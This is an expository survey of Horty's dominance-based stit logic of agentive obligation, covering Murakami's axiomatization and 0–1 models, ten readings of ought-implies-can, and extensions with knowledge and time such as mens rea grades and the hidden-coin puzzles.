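# Axioms and extensions of John Horty's utilitarian stit logic of obligation

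## Horty's definition of what an agent ought to do (2001)

Deontic logic studies reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition, such as whether someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, or whether a person who ought to help must be able to help. Ernst Mally built an early formal system in 1926. The system failed because, as McNamara explains in the survey *Deontic Logic*, its axioms made "it ought to be that p" provably equivalent to plain p, which implies that everything that ought to happen does happen. Georg Henrik von Wright restarted the field in 1951 with ideas from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In the standard systems that followed, p ought to be the case if p is true in all the ideal possible worlds.

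That account leaves out agents and their options. In *Agency and Deontic Logic*, the philosopher John Horty (2001) developed one that includes them, based on a comparison of choices from his 1996 article *Agency and obligation*. Roughly, an agent ought to do whatever all of the agent's best choices have in common, and one choice is better than another only if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do. Horty calls this view dominance act utilitarianism.

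Obligation needs its own logic because people break their obligations. If p is necessary, then p is true, but p can be obligatory and false, as when a driver who ought to stop drives on. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) apply Horty's logic to self-driving cars. They chose it because it can express four statements, no two of which are equivalent: the car will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes.

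### Moments, histories and choices

Horty took his model of action from stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), which Nuel Belnap and others had developed from Arthur Prior's picture of branching time. A *moment* is a momentary state of the world. Moments form a tree that branches only towards the future, and a *history* is one complete branch through it. H(m) is the set of histories that pass through moment m. "There will be a sea battle" may be true on some of these histories and false on others, so a formula is true or false at a pair m/h, where h is a history through m. The formula □φ ("it is settled that φ") is true at m/h if φ is true at m on every history in H(m), and ◇φ is true at m/h if φ is true at m on at least one of them.

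At each moment m, every agent has a set of *choices* that partition H(m), so each history through m lies in exactly one of the agent's choices. Choosing therefore narrows down the possible histories, but seldom to a single one. A choice *guarantees* φ if φ is true on every history in it, and [i]φ ("agent i sees to it that φ") is true at m/h if the choice of i that contains h guarantees φ. The formula ◇[i]φ then means that i can see to it that φ, so ability needs no separate symbol.

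The choices satisfy two conditions. First, if two histories share a later moment, no choice made now can separate them. Second, agents are *independent*, meaning that any combination of choices, one for each agent, has at least one history in common. An agent's choice therefore cannot rule out any option another agent has at the same moment.

Guaranteeing an outcome is a demanding standard. In a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, McNamara (2003) imagines a gunman who fires and hits, although a gust of wind could have carried the bullet wide. None of the gunman's choices guaranteed the hit, so by this definition he did not see to it that the victim was hit. McNamara says this "smacks of getting away with murder". The operator is also lax about settled truths, which hold on every history, so every agent sees to it that the sun will rise. Stit logicians often add a "deliberative" version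 that excludes settled truths, but Horty's ought uses the simpler [i].

### Comparing choices state by state

Each history has a numerical *value* that is the same for all agents and at every moment. Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, objects that a single scale cannot represent conflicts between individual and collective welfare, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a fair ethical objection, but the definitions below compare choices for one agent at a time and would keep their form if each agent had a separate scale.

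Suppose agent i chooses between K1 and K2 while agent j chooses between S1 and S2. One history results from each combination, with these values:

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 8 | 3 |
| K2 | 6 | 1 |

The obvious test would count K1 as better if each of its outcomes were worth at least as much as each outcome of K2. K1 fails that test, because K2 can yield 6 and K1 can yield 3. Yet i has a good argument for K1. If j picks S1, 8 beats 6; if j picks S2, 3 beats 1; and j must pick one of them. The 6 and the 3 arise under different choices by j, which i cannot influence, so there is no reason to set them against each other. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, and Horty's definitions make it exact:

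- A *state*, from i's point of view, is a combination of choices by all the other agents.
- K *weakly dominates* K′ if, in every state S, each history in K ∩ S is worth at least as much as each history in K′ ∩ S.
- K *strictly dominates* K′ if K weakly dominates K′ and K′ does not weakly dominate K.
- K is *optimal* if no other choice of i strictly dominates it.

K1 strictly dominates K2, so K1 is the only optimal choice.

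In Horty's definition, states consist only of other agents' choices, and this restriction matters a good deal. The course notes *Session 10* (2019) retell Horty's case of a student who may study or slack. Slacking is worth 6 with a pass and 2 with a fail, while studying is worth 4 and 0. If "pass" and "fail" are treated as states, slacking is better in both and therefore dominates. That is bad advice, because studying makes a pass likely. Using invented chances of passing of 80 percent after studying and 10 percent after slacking, the notes compute expected values of 3.2 for studying and 2.4 for slacking. Horty's definition avoids the bad advice because no other agent chooses whether the student passes, so there is only one state. Within it, passing after studying (4) is better than failing after slacking (2), and neither choice dominates.

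However, the restriction excludes sure-thing reasoning about chance events. If a coin toss replaces agent j in the table above, with the values unchanged, K1 no longer dominates K2, because the coin is not an agent and the 6 and the 3 now fall within the same state. This happens even though the toss is as independent of i as j was. To recover the sure-thing argument, one has to model the coin as an extra agent.

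### The truth clause

Horty writes "agent α ought to see to it that A" as ⊙[α cstit: A]. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) uses ⊗iφ for "agent i ought to see to it that φ". When i has finitely many choices, ⊗iφ is true at a moment if and only if every optimal choice of i guarantees φ. In the table, i ought to take K1, but it does not follow that i ought to bring about the outcome worth 8, because whether K1 leads to that outcome depends on j's choice.

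If the 1 is raised to 5, K2 is worth 6 and 5. K1 is then better in S1 and K2 is better in S2, so neither dominates and both are optimal. An obligation must now hold on all four histories, so only what is already settled is obligatory. A cautious agent might prefer K2, whose worst outcome is 5, to K1, whose worst outcome is 3, but dominance does not depend on comparing worst outcomes. If a third choice K3 is added, worth 2 and 0, both K1 and K2 strictly dominate it. Then i ought to take K1 or K2, but has no obligation to take either one in particular.

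The same pattern can leave a group worse off than it need be. In an exercise from *Session 10*, Rick and Morty can each invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing. The result is worth 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if they invite the same guest, 1 if only one of them invites someone, and 0 if neither does. Each ought to invite A or B, but neither has a duty about which. Both can therefore meet their individual obligations by inviting A, with a result worth only 2. Horty extends the definitions to groups by treating a group as a single chooser. Under this extension, the pair ought to see to it that both guests are invited.

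The short definition fails when choices can improve without end. Let an agent, alone, name any whole number and receive that value. Every choice has a better one above it, so none is optimal, and "every optimal choice guarantees φ" is true of any φ whatever, contradictions included. Horty's full clause covers this case as well. ⊗iφ is true at m/h if and only if, for every choice K of i at m that does not guarantee φ, there is a choice K′ such that

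1. K′ strictly dominates K,
2. K′ guarantees φ, and
3. every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees φ.

Bartha's informal summary of the clause requires only that a dominating choice guarantee φ. That is too weak for the number game. Every odd number has an even number above it, so the agent would have to name an even number and, by the same argument, an odd one. The full clause also requires every choice above K′ to guarantee φ, which removes both obligations. The agent must still name a number over a thousand, since 1,001 beats every number that is a thousand or less, and every number that beats 1,001 is also over a thousand. The same holds for a million and any other bound. The agent can meet each of these obligations, but any number the agent names will violate some of them.

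The demand on every choice that weakly dominates K′ does not already cover K′ itself, because weak dominance is not reflexive. McNamara points out that a set of histories is "as good as itself" only if all its members have equal value. For example, a choice that can yield 1 or 0 in the same state does not weakly dominate itself, since 0 is less than 1.

With finitely many choices, the full clause and the short one are equivalent. Suppose the full clause holds and K is optimal. If K did not guarantee φ, some K′ would strictly dominate it, and K would not be optimal. So every optimal choice guarantees φ. Conversely, suppose every optimal choice guarantees φ, and let K be a choice that does not. Then K is not optimal, so some choice strictly dominates it. If that choice is not optimal either, another strictly dominates it, and so on. Strict dominance is transitive and has no cycles, so with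 finitely many choices this sequence ends at an optimal K′ that strictly dominates K, and K′ guarantees φ. Finally, let K″ weakly dominate K′. Any choice that strictly dominated K″ would also strictly dominate K′, which is impossible because K′ is optimal. So K″ is optimal and guarantees φ. Transitivity here depends on the independence of agents, which ensures that every choice contains at least one history in every state.

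The definition also handles the gunman case better than [i] did. Suppose every history without a hit has value 10 and every history with a hit has value 0. Holding fire guarantees 10, while firing yields 10 or 0, so holding fire strictly dominates firing. The gunman therefore ought to see to it that the victim is not hit, and a hit violates that obligation regardless of the wind.

### Why "it ought to be that she does it" is different

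Before Horty, a common way to bring agents into deontic logic was to read "Ann ought to do it" as "it ought to be that Ann does it". Horty calls this the Meinong–Chisholm analysis, after the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. To state this analysis in the stit model, assume that some histories through m are best. Then it ought to be that φ if φ is true on all the best histories, and i ought to see to it that φ if [i]φ is true on all of them.

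Horty defends this analysis against older objections before rejecting it. Peter Geach had argued that the analysis turns any duty of Fred's to dance with Ginger into a duty of Ginger's to dance with Fred, since Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred. Horty replies that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are different propositions, even though the dance is the same.

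Horty does accept an objection to the Meinong–Chisholm analysis that involves a gamble. An agent can bet 5 dollars on a toss, ending with 10 or 0, or keep the 5. The agent gambles in the best history, which is worth 10, so the analysis implies that the agent ought to gamble, even if the chance of winning is one in a million. On the dominance definition, neither choice dominates the other, because gambling can turn out worse than keeping the money (0 against 5) or better (10 against 5). Both choices are therefore optimal, and the agent has no duty to gamble or to refrain.

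It can also happen that an agent ought to do something, but it is not the case that it ought to be that the agent does it. Suppose one choice is worth 5 in both states, and a second is worth 5 in S1 and 0 in S2. The first strictly dominates the second, so the agent ought to take it. But one of the best histories lies in the second choice, so it is not the case that it ought to be that the agent takes the first.

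Bartha notes that the gambling example doesn't suit a utilitarian scale, because the bookmaker's losses should count too. If both parties count equally, every outcome is equally good and the example no longer works. Bartha replaces it with a decision about whether to allow research that could bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. McNamara doubts the step from "the agent ought to win" to "the agent ought to gamble". It relies on the principle that whatever an ideal outcome requires ought itself to be the case, which philosophers had long questioned on other grounds. If the principle fails for "ought to be", the gambling example no longer refutes the Meinong–Chisholm analysis. The dominance definition would not be refuted either, but there would be less reason to prefer it to that analysis.

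McNamara also makes a more practical complaint, which is harder to answer. Suppose someone has promised to be somewhere and can get there only by car. At every junction another driver could run the light and kill them. If that happens, staying at home is better, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and the definition yields no obligation to keep the appointment. The same argument applies to most everyday duties. Horty deliberately left out probabilities because he held that they are often unavailable or meaningless for other agents' choices. The resulting ought suits people who know nothing about what others will do, and few people are in that position.

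### From a semantics to axioms

Under this definition, ought implies can (⊗iφ implies ◇[i]φ), because with finitely many choices there is always an optimal one, and it guarantees whatever i ought to see to. Two agents also cannot have conflicting obligations. If i ought to secure φ and j ought to secure not-φ, then i has a choice that guarantees φ and j has one that guarantees not-φ. By independence, some history lies in both choices, and φ would be both true and false there. McNamara adds that the ought obeys all the laws of standard deontic logic.

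Horty's book mainly provides a semantics, which describes the models and when a formula is true in them. A formula is *valid* if it is true at every moment and history of every model. An *axiomatization* is a list of axioms and rules for deriving further formulas. It is *sound* if it yields only valid formulas and *complete* if it yields all of them. Proving soundness requires checking each axiom and rule. Proving completeness is usually harder, because it requires showing that every formula the axioms do not yield is false in some model. A logic is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any formula and always stop with the right verdict on whether it is valid. Completeness alone does not ensure decidability, because a computer can list the consequences of the axioms one by one, but a formula that has not appeared yet may appear later or never. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*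 (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) credits Yuko Murakami with axiomatizing Horty's ought.

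## Murakami's axioms and what they revealed (2004 onward)

Horty's definition specifies when an obligation is true. In *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, Murakami (2004) gave axioms for obligation in this sense and judged that the logic of the dominance ought is not essentially different from standard deontic logic. The completeness proof largely explains this similarity.

### One moment, many worlds

Formulas built from □, [i] and ⊗i concern a single moment, so Murakami could leave out the tree. A model in this simplified semantics consists of a set W of *worlds*, each standing for one history through the moment; for each agent, a partition of W into choices; and a function that gives each world a real number as its value. □φ is true if φ is true at every world in W, and [i]φ is true at a world if φ is true throughout the choice of i that contains it. States, dominance and ⊗i keep Horty's definitions.

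Agents are still independent, so any combination of choices, one per agent, shares at least one world. Murakami's 2007 conference talk, *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, shows how easy it is to break this condition. In the example, two people could move to the UK for a job in logic or stay in Japan for other work. Removing the non-logic option makes moving to the UK dominant, but it also leaves some combinations of choices empty, so the result is no longer a model.

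### The axioms

The list below follows van Berkel and Lyon, who credit this part of their system to Murakami. The formula ⟨i⟩φ abbreviates ¬[i]¬φ and means that i's choice leaves φ possible.

| Principle | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| S5 for □ | □(φ→ψ)→(□φ→□ψ); □φ→φ; ◇φ→□◇φ | Settled truths have settled consequences; what is settled is true; what is possible is possible whatever anyone chooses. |
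| S5 for [i] | [i](φ→ψ)→([i]φ→[i]ψ); [i]φ→φ; ⟨i⟩φ→[i]⟨i⟩φ | The same three principles, applied within one choice of i. |
| Independence | (◇[1]φ₁∧…∧◇[n]φₙ)→◇([1]φ₁∧…∧[n]φₙ) | If each agent can see to something, all of them can do so together. |
| Distribution | ⊗i(φ→ψ)→(⊗iφ→⊗iψ) | Obligations carry over to what they imply. |
| Bridge | □φ→([i]φ∧⊗iφ) | Every agent sees to whatever is settled, and ought to. |
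| Ought implies can | ⊗iφ→◇[i]φ | Some choice of i guarantees what i ought to see to. |
| Settled duties | ◇⊗iφ→□⊗iφ | What i ought to do now does not depend on what anyone chooses now. |
| Monotonicity | □([i]φ→[i]ψ)→(⊗iφ→⊗iψ) | If every choice that guarantees φ also guarantees ψ, a duty to secure φ brings a duty to secure ψ. |

Two rules complete the system: from φ and φ→ψ, infer ψ; and from a theorem φ, infer □φ. Together with the bridge and distribution principles, the second rule makes ⊗i a *normal* operator. This means that if φ is a theorem, so is ⊗iφ, and if ψ follows logically from φ, then ⊗iψ follows from ⊗iφ.

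In the 2007 talk, Murakami numbers the axioms for □, [i] and ⊗i as A1 to A3 and adds an axiom A8 for identity between agents. That leaves A4 to A7, exactly enough numbers for the four principles at the bottom of the table. Murakami needs A8 because the language has an identity sign, so two names may refer to one person. Independence must therefore be limited to distinct agents. Mark Twain can speak and Samuel Clemens can stay silent, but not both at once, because they are the same man. Van Berkel and Lyon give each agent a single label, so they can omit the axiom.

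The two versions also differ in what may follow the ought. Murakami allows only statements about an agent's action, to respect Horty's contrast between what someone ought to do and what ought to be, while Van Berkel and Lyon allow any φ. This matters little because the axioms make ⊗iφ and ⊗i[i]φ equivalent. ⊗iφ→⊗i[i]φ follows by monotonicity from the S5 theorem [i]φ→[i][i]φ, and the converse holds because [i]φ implies φ.

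Lyon (2021), in *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications*, uses this fact to simplify the list, replacing "ought implies can" and monotonicity with ⊗iφ→⊗i[i]φ and ⊗iφ→¬⊗i¬φ (an agent's obligations are consistent). The theorems are the same. To derive "ought implies can", suppose that i ought to secure φ but cannot. Then ¬[i]φ is settled, so ⊗i¬[i]φ holds by the bridge principle. But ⊗iφ also gives ⊗i[i]φ, which the consistency axiom rules out. Monotonicity follows because if [i]φ→[i]ψ is settled, it is also obligatory, so ⊗i[i]φ yields ⊗i[i]ψ and hence ⊗iψ.

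### Zeros and ones are enough

Given a formula that the axioms do not prove, Lyon's completeness proof builds a model that falsifies it. Each world is a set of formulas that is consistent with the axioms but would become inconsistent if any other formula were added. A world is *ideal* for agent i if it contains every ψ such that i ought to see to ψ. The axioms ensure that the model has the required structure. For instance, if we pick any world for each agent and collect the formulas that the agent sees to there, the independence axiom ensures that these collections are jointly consistent. Some world therefore contains them all, and it lies in each agent's choice at the world picked for that agent.

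A model of this kind still lacks values, and it can be infinite. Murakami found that every consistent formula has a finite model whose only values are 0 and 1. One way to assign them is to give a world 1 if it lies in an ideal choice of every agent, and 0 otherwise. The table from the previous section, with values 8, 3, 6 and 1, shows how this works. K1 is the only optimal choice for i. Since both agents share one scale, S1 is the only optimal choice for j (8 beats 3 and 6 beats 1). The new values are:

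| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 1 | 0 |
| K2 | 0 | 0 |

K1 beats K2 by 1 to 0 in S1 and ties with it in S2, so K1 still strictly dominates K2. The same reasoning favours S1 for j, so every obligation is unchanged. In the variant where K2 yields 6 and 5, both of i's choices were optimal and j still had to take S1. Both cells under S1 now receive 1 and both cells under S2 receive 0, so K1 and K2 tie in every state and both remain optimal.

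The construction relies on independence twice. If no world lay in both K1 and S1, no world would be assigned the value 1, and nobody would have a duty to choose either way. If no world lay in both K2 and S1, there would be no K2 world to compare with K1 in S1, the only state where K1 does better, so K1 would no longer strictly dominate K2.

Finite models also make the logic decidable. Given a formula, one program can list the theorems while another checks ever larger finite models for one in which the formula is false. One of them must succeed, though it could take very long. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, cite a result by Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard that the decision problem for stit logic without obligations is NP-complete with one agent and NEXPTIME-complete with several. Roughly, with several agents the work can grow exponentially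 with the length of the formula even if the procedure always guesses correctly, and adding obligations cannot make the problem easier.

### What the logic cannot see

Murakami explains the real-numbered values as a way to represent second-best and third-best possibilities. By the 0–1 result, the same formulas are valid whether values range over all real numbers or only over 0 and 1, so no formula of the language can express these distinctions. Murakami adds that the same formulas are also valid if each agent has a separate scale. Bartha's objection that a single scale hides conflicts of interest therefore applies to Horty's models but not to the axioms.

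Even Horty's state-by-state comparison, the most distinctive part of his definition, does not affect the axioms. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen define dominance without states, by comparing every outcome of one choice with every outcome of the other. In the original table, K1 then no longer dominates K2, because K1's 3 is less than K2's 6, and i no longer has a duty to take K1. Yet with finitely many choices, both definitions make the same formulas valid. In a 0–1 model of the kind just described, a choice that is not ideal contains only outcomes of value 0, while an ideal choice contains at least one of value 1, so both ways of comparing select the same choices.

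Allowing infinitely many choices doesn't change the axioms either. In Murakami's version of the number game from the previous section, the worlds are the natural numbers, each is a choice by itself, and Value(n) = n. No set of ideal worlds could reproduce all the agent's duties, since an ideal number would have to exceed every number. But a single formula mentions only finitely many propositions. For example, if p means "greater than 2" and q means "greater than 1,000", three worlds are enough to make both obligatory: one with value 0 where neither holds, one with value 0 where only p holds, and one with value 1 where both hold.

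If values matter only because they determine which choices are optimal, models can leave them out. In the simplest models of this kind, from Lyon and van Berkel, each agent i has a nonempty set of ideal worlds. If the set contains a world, it also contains every other world in i's choice at that world. ⊗iφ is true if φ is true at all of i's ideal worlds. "Ought implies can" follows because i's choice at any ideal world contains only ideal worlds, so if ⊗iφ is true, that choice guarantees φ.

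Van Berkel and Lyon proved that models with and without values validate the same formulas. Given a value-free model in which φ is false, they assign values by three rules:

1. Within a state, a world in an ideal choice of i is worth at least as much as a world outside i's ideal choices.
2. A world where all agents choose ideally is worth more than any world where some agent does not.
3. Within a state, all worlds in ideal choices of i are worth the same.

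The ideal choices are then the optimal ones, and φ stays false. Values of 0 and 1 satisfy these rules, but so would 3, 2, 2 and 1 in the small table. This extra freedom is useful because, as van Berkel and Lyon point out, fixed 0–1 values cause problems when time is added to the logic. For the other direction they rely on the axioms, since every formula that is valid without values is derivable, and every derivable formula is valid with values. A direct conversion would fail for the number game, which has no optimal choice to mark as ideal.

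Lyon and van Berkel give an example in which duties can be modelled more directly without values. Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other on a two-lane road in the UK, and each can keep left or keep right. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. The law requires each to keep left, so a value-free model marks keeping left as ideal. To get the same duties from dominance, one could give 1 to the world where both keep left and 0 to the other three. But this gives the same value to a crash as to the world where both keep right and nobody gets hurt, so the values show only whether everyone has complied, not how good each outcome is.

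### Ross's paradox and Murakami's verdict

For a single agent, the value-free models are almost the same as those of standard deontic logic, which also defines obligation by a non-empty set of ideal worlds. Murakami concluded from this in 2004 that the ought is a normal operator and that the paradoxes of deontic logic therefore occur in Horty's logic too.

The logic also rules out conflicting duties, as standard deontic logic does. If ⊗iφ and ⊗i¬φ both held, agent i would be obligated to see to φ∧¬φ. By "ought implies can", i would then have a choice that guarantees a contradiction. This is impossible, because every choice contains at least one world and no world makes a contradiction true. Anyone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas, such as having made two promises when one can keep only one of them, has to reject this result.

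The best-known paradox is due to the philosopher Alf Ross. Someone ought to post a letter. It follows that the person ought to post it or burn it:

1. p→(p∨b) is a theorem, where p is "the letter is posted" and b is "the letter is burned".
2. So [i]p→[i](p∨b) is a theorem, and by the rule for □ it is settled.
3. By monotonicity, ⊗ip→⊗i(p∨b).

In ordinary English, the conclusion "you ought to post it or burn it" suggests that both options are acceptable. A common reply is that the formula does not imply this, so it is harmless but a poor translation of the English sentence. If posting is the only optimal choice, it guarantees that the letter is posted or burned, among many other things. Someone who burns the letter fulfils this weak obligation but violates the obligation to post it.

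Murakami wanted to change the logic instead, and called for agency operators that are not monotonic. The "deliberative" version of [i] was an obvious candidate because it excludes settled truths, so an agent who sees to something does not automatically see to every weaker statement it implies. Murakami argued in 2007 that this is not enough, because the paradox returns in a stronger form if one adds that the agent must be able to carry out a commanded action. The deliberative requirement is also easy to meet. For example, if the agent can also leave the letter in a drawer, then "posted or burned" could have been false, so posting the letter still counts as seeing to it that the letter is posted or burned.

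Murakami's own proposal, the "partitionistic" operator, requires φ to be true at all worlds in the choice and at no others. The choice to post meets this condition for "the letter is posted", but no single choice meets it for "posted or burned", so the inference fails. The condition is so severe, however, that if the agent can post the letter at the corner or at the station, and these are separate choices, the agent cannot see to it that the letter is posted, because neither choice includes all the worlds where it is. In a 2005 dissertation, Murakami axiomatized a modal logic of partitions and showed that it is decidable.

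Murakami's verdict is right about ⊗i taken alone, but it understates what the operator does in combination with choices and other agents. "Ought implies can" and independence together imply (⊗iφ∧⊗jψ)→◇([i]φ∧[j]ψ) for distinct agents i and j, which means that two agents can together do what each ought to do. Standard deontic logic cannot state this because it has no operators for choice.

### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

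The axiom ⊗iφ→◇[i]φ builds one particular reading of "ought implies can" into the logic. Van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, object that most philosophers who have discussed the principle defend something weaker or stronger. They distinguish ten readings:

| Ought implies | ⊗iφ implies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬⊗i¬φ | The agent's duties are consistent. |
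| Actual possibility | ◇φ | φ can come true now. |
| Ability | ◇[i]φ | The agent can guarantee φ. |
| Violability | ◇¬φ | φ can fail. |
| Refrainability | ◇[i]¬[i]φ | The agent can refrain from seeing to φ. |
| Opportunity | ◇φ∧◇¬φ | φ can come true and can fail. |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[i]φ∧◇φ∧◇¬φ | The agent can guarantee φ, and φ can fail. |
| Control | ◇[i]φ∧◇[i]¬φ | The agent can guarantee φ and can guarantee its opposite. |
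| Normative possibility | ⊗i◇φ | φ ought to be possible. |
| Normative ability | ⊗i◇[i]φ | The agent ought to be able to guarantee φ. |

Horty's logic contains the ability reading, which implies the two weaker readings, actual possibility and logical consistency. To separate the three, van Berkel and Lyon loosen the value-free models so that ideal worlds may lie outside the present moment. Someone tied to a chair can then have a duty to open the window, because the window is open in all the ideal worlds, even though none of those worlds is reachable. This duty is logically consistent but not actually possible to fulfil. Requiring ideal worlds to lie within the moment restores actual possibility. Also requiring some choice to consist entirely of ideal worlds restores ability.

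The stronger readings face a different obstacle, because in a normal logic every agent ought to see to it that 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody can violate that duty. Adding ⊗iφ→◇¬φ as an axiom would therefore make the system inconsistent. Van Berkel and Lyon instead define a deliberative ought, ⊗iφ∧◇¬φ, and a stronger one, ⊗iφ∧◇[i]¬φ, and restate the principles in terms of these. Violability is then true by definition, and they concede that the solution may look ad hoc. As alternatives, they suggest taking the deliberative oughts as primitive operators or adding a symbol that marks sanctions.

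Van Berkel and Lyon introduce refrainability as a strengthening of violability, for cases where only a gust of wind could undo what the agent ought to do. In stit logic the two are equivalent, because if φ can fail in some choice, that choice does not guarantee φ, and taking it is a way of refraining. Control is much more demanding, and van Berkel and Lyon suspect that it is too strong. In the gunman example from the previous section, holding fire guarantees that the victim is not hit, but because of the wind no choice guarantees a hit. So on the control reading, the gunman has no duty to see to it that the victim is not hit.

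## Adding knowledge and time (2008–2021)

Someone who doesn't know a locked safe's combination can still open it in the sense of ◇[i]φ, because one available choice, entering the right numbers, guarantees that it opens. If opening it is best, Horty's definition implies that the person ought to open it. Whether the person deserves blame for failing depends on what they know, and Horty's original language has no operator for knowledge. Axioms about a single moment also cannot describe duties that last, such as a promise to do something eventually. Logicians have added knowledge and time to stit logic, but some of the resulting systems represent obligation without comparing choices.

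### Guilty minds

In most legal systems an act is criminal only if the agent had a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. American law grades guilt from acting purposefully, through acting knowingly, recklessly or negligently, down to strict liability, where the agent's state of mind is irrelevant. Broersen's *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (2009, published in a journal in 2011) expresses most of these grades in stit logic, but not purposeful wrongdoing, because the logic has no operators for goals.

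In this logic, actions take effect one step later. The formula Xφ means that φ holds in the next state, and [i xstit]φ means that agent i sees to it that φ holds in the next state. Broersen gives a philosophical reason for the delay, that acting takes time, and a technical one, that ordinary stit logic with operators for every group of agents is undecidable and has no finite axiomatization.

Kiφ ("i knows that φ") is true at a moment and history if φ is true at every moment-history pair that i cannot distinguish from it. The operator obeys the S5 principles, so whatever i knows is true, and i knows what i knows and does not know. Because the uncertainty concerns pairs and not whole moments, agents can know which choice they are making, and Ki[i xstit]φ means that i *knowingly* sees to it that φ. Three axioms connect knowledge with action:

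- KiXφ→Ki[i xstit]φ: all that i can know about the next state is what i knowingly brings about, so i cannot know what others are choosing at the same time.
- Ki[i xstit]φ→XKiφ: agents remember the effects of what they knowingly did.
- ◇Ki[i xstit]φ→Ki◇[i xstit]φ: if i can knowingly secure φ, then i knows that some available choice secures it.

Obligation enters through a special proposition V, "there is a violation", an idea that Bartha had already used in stit logic. An obligation to secure φ then means that failing in a specified way brings about V, and each grade of guilt corresponds to a different way of failing:

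| Grade of guilt | Obligation to secure φ | When i violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | □(¬[i xstit]φ→[i xstit]V) | i's choice does not guarantee φ. |
| Knowingly | □(Ki[i xstit]¬φ→[i xstit]V) | i knowingly guarantees the opposite of φ. |

Broersen describes a train passenger who unknowingly carries a deadly disease, sits down next to someone and infects them. If φ is "the neighbour stays healthy", the passenger violates the strict obligation but not the other one. A passenger who knew about the disease and that sitting there would transmit it would violate both.

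Broersen's formula for recklessness, □(¬Ki[i xstit]φ→[i xstit]V), is less convincing. It requires i to secure φ knowingly, so the unsuspecting passenger violates it too, although recklessness in law requires awareness of the risk. The formula also implies the strict-liability obligation, so it allows fewer excuses than strict liability does. An intermediate version, □(Ki¬[i xstit]φ→[i xstit]V), is closer to the legal idea because it applies only when i knows that the choice leaves φ unsecured.

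Broersen also claims that the strict obligation obeys standard deontic logic, including the principle that duties are consistent. The claim fails if every choice leads to a violation, because i is then obligated to secure everything, contradictions included. It holds if we add the assumption ◇¬[i xstit]V, that i can avoid a violation. Since obligation is only an abbreviation here, the completeness proof for action and knowledge carries over. But the modeller can make V true anywhere, and nothing connects it with the value of outcomes, so the system does not include Horty's ought.

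### Betting on a hidden coin

Adding Ki to Horty's own ought leads to trouble, as Horty showed with three puzzles about a coin. Agent j puts a coin on the table and hides it. Agent i may then bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. A correct bet wins 10 euros and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in x, the payment for not betting:

| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
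| Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Do not bet | x | x |

Let x be 10. Not betting brings 10 for certain, while betting risks getting nothing, so i plainly ought not to bet. Agent j has already acted, however, so the two columns are two different moments, and i is at one of them. If the coin shows heads, betting on heads and not betting are both worth 10, so both are optimal. If it shows tails, the same holds for betting on tails and not betting. Horty's definition therefore does not imply, at either moment, that i ought not to bet.

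The order of events causes the problem. If j placed the coin at the same moment as i bet, i would know the same things, but the columns would be states. Not betting would then strictly dominate both bets, and Horty's original definition would give the right answer.

Horty's solution uses *action types*, which Horty and Eric Pacuit had introduced into stit logic. Betting on heads is one action type, available at both moments, though it wins at one and loses at the other. Roughly, an agent knowingly sees to it that φ if the type of action they perform guarantees φ at every moment they consider possible, and Horty defines the new ought by comparing action types across all those moments.

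Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept Horty's verdicts but object to the formalism he uses to reach them. It requires uncertainty to hold between whole moments, so the ordinary knowledge operator cannot represent i's knowledge of which bet i is making. It also requires that the same action types be available at moments i cannot tell apart, and they argue that expressing this condition would take infinitely many axioms. When they wrote, nobody knew whether a finite axiomatization existed for a language that names the types.

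Their alternative separates an *objective* ought, which is Horty's ⊗i, from a *subjective* one, written here as ⊗ˢi. As in Broersen's logic, uncertainty relates moment-history pairs. Let K be a choice of i at m, and let m′ be a moment that i cannot tell apart from m. The *counterpart* of K at m′ consists of the histories h′ through m′ such that, for some h in K, i cannot distinguish m′/h′ from m/h. The definitions then follow Horty's:

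- K *subjectively* weakly dominates K′ if, at every such m′ and in every state there, each outcome of K's counterpart is worth at least as much as each outcome of the counterpart of K′.
- Strict dominance and optimality are defined from this as before.
- With finitely many choices, ⊗ˢiφ is true at m if and only if, for every subjectively optimal choice K and every such m′, the counterpart of K at m′ guarantees φ.

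Since m is one of the moments m′, the comparison includes i's actual situation. In effect, moments that i cannot tell apart play the role that states play in the original definition. When x is 10, not betting is worth 10 at both moments, while a bet on heads is worth 10 at one and 0 at the other, and a bet on tails is worth the reverse. Not betting strictly dominates both bets, so i subjectively ought not to bet.

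When x is 5, a correct bet is the only objectively optimal choice at either moment. Horty's original ought therefore implies that i ought to bet, despite the risk of losing a safe 5 euros, and i knows this. Subjectively, no choice dominates another, so i has no subjective duty to bet or not to bet. When x is 0, i knows that i objectively ought to win but has no way of winning knowingly. Since either bet may lose, i has no subjective duty to win. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen count not betting among the optimal choices in this case, but their own definition excludes it because each bet strictly dominates it. So i subjectively ought to bet on one side or the other.

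Both approaches give the same verdicts on the points Horty raised, so the dispute is mostly about convenience. The need to match up actions across moments has not gone away either. It is now part of the uncertainty relation, which groups betting on heads at one moment with betting on heads at the other. The gain is a finite list of axioms, among them:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| Kiφ→[i]φ | i knows only what i's own choice guarantees. |
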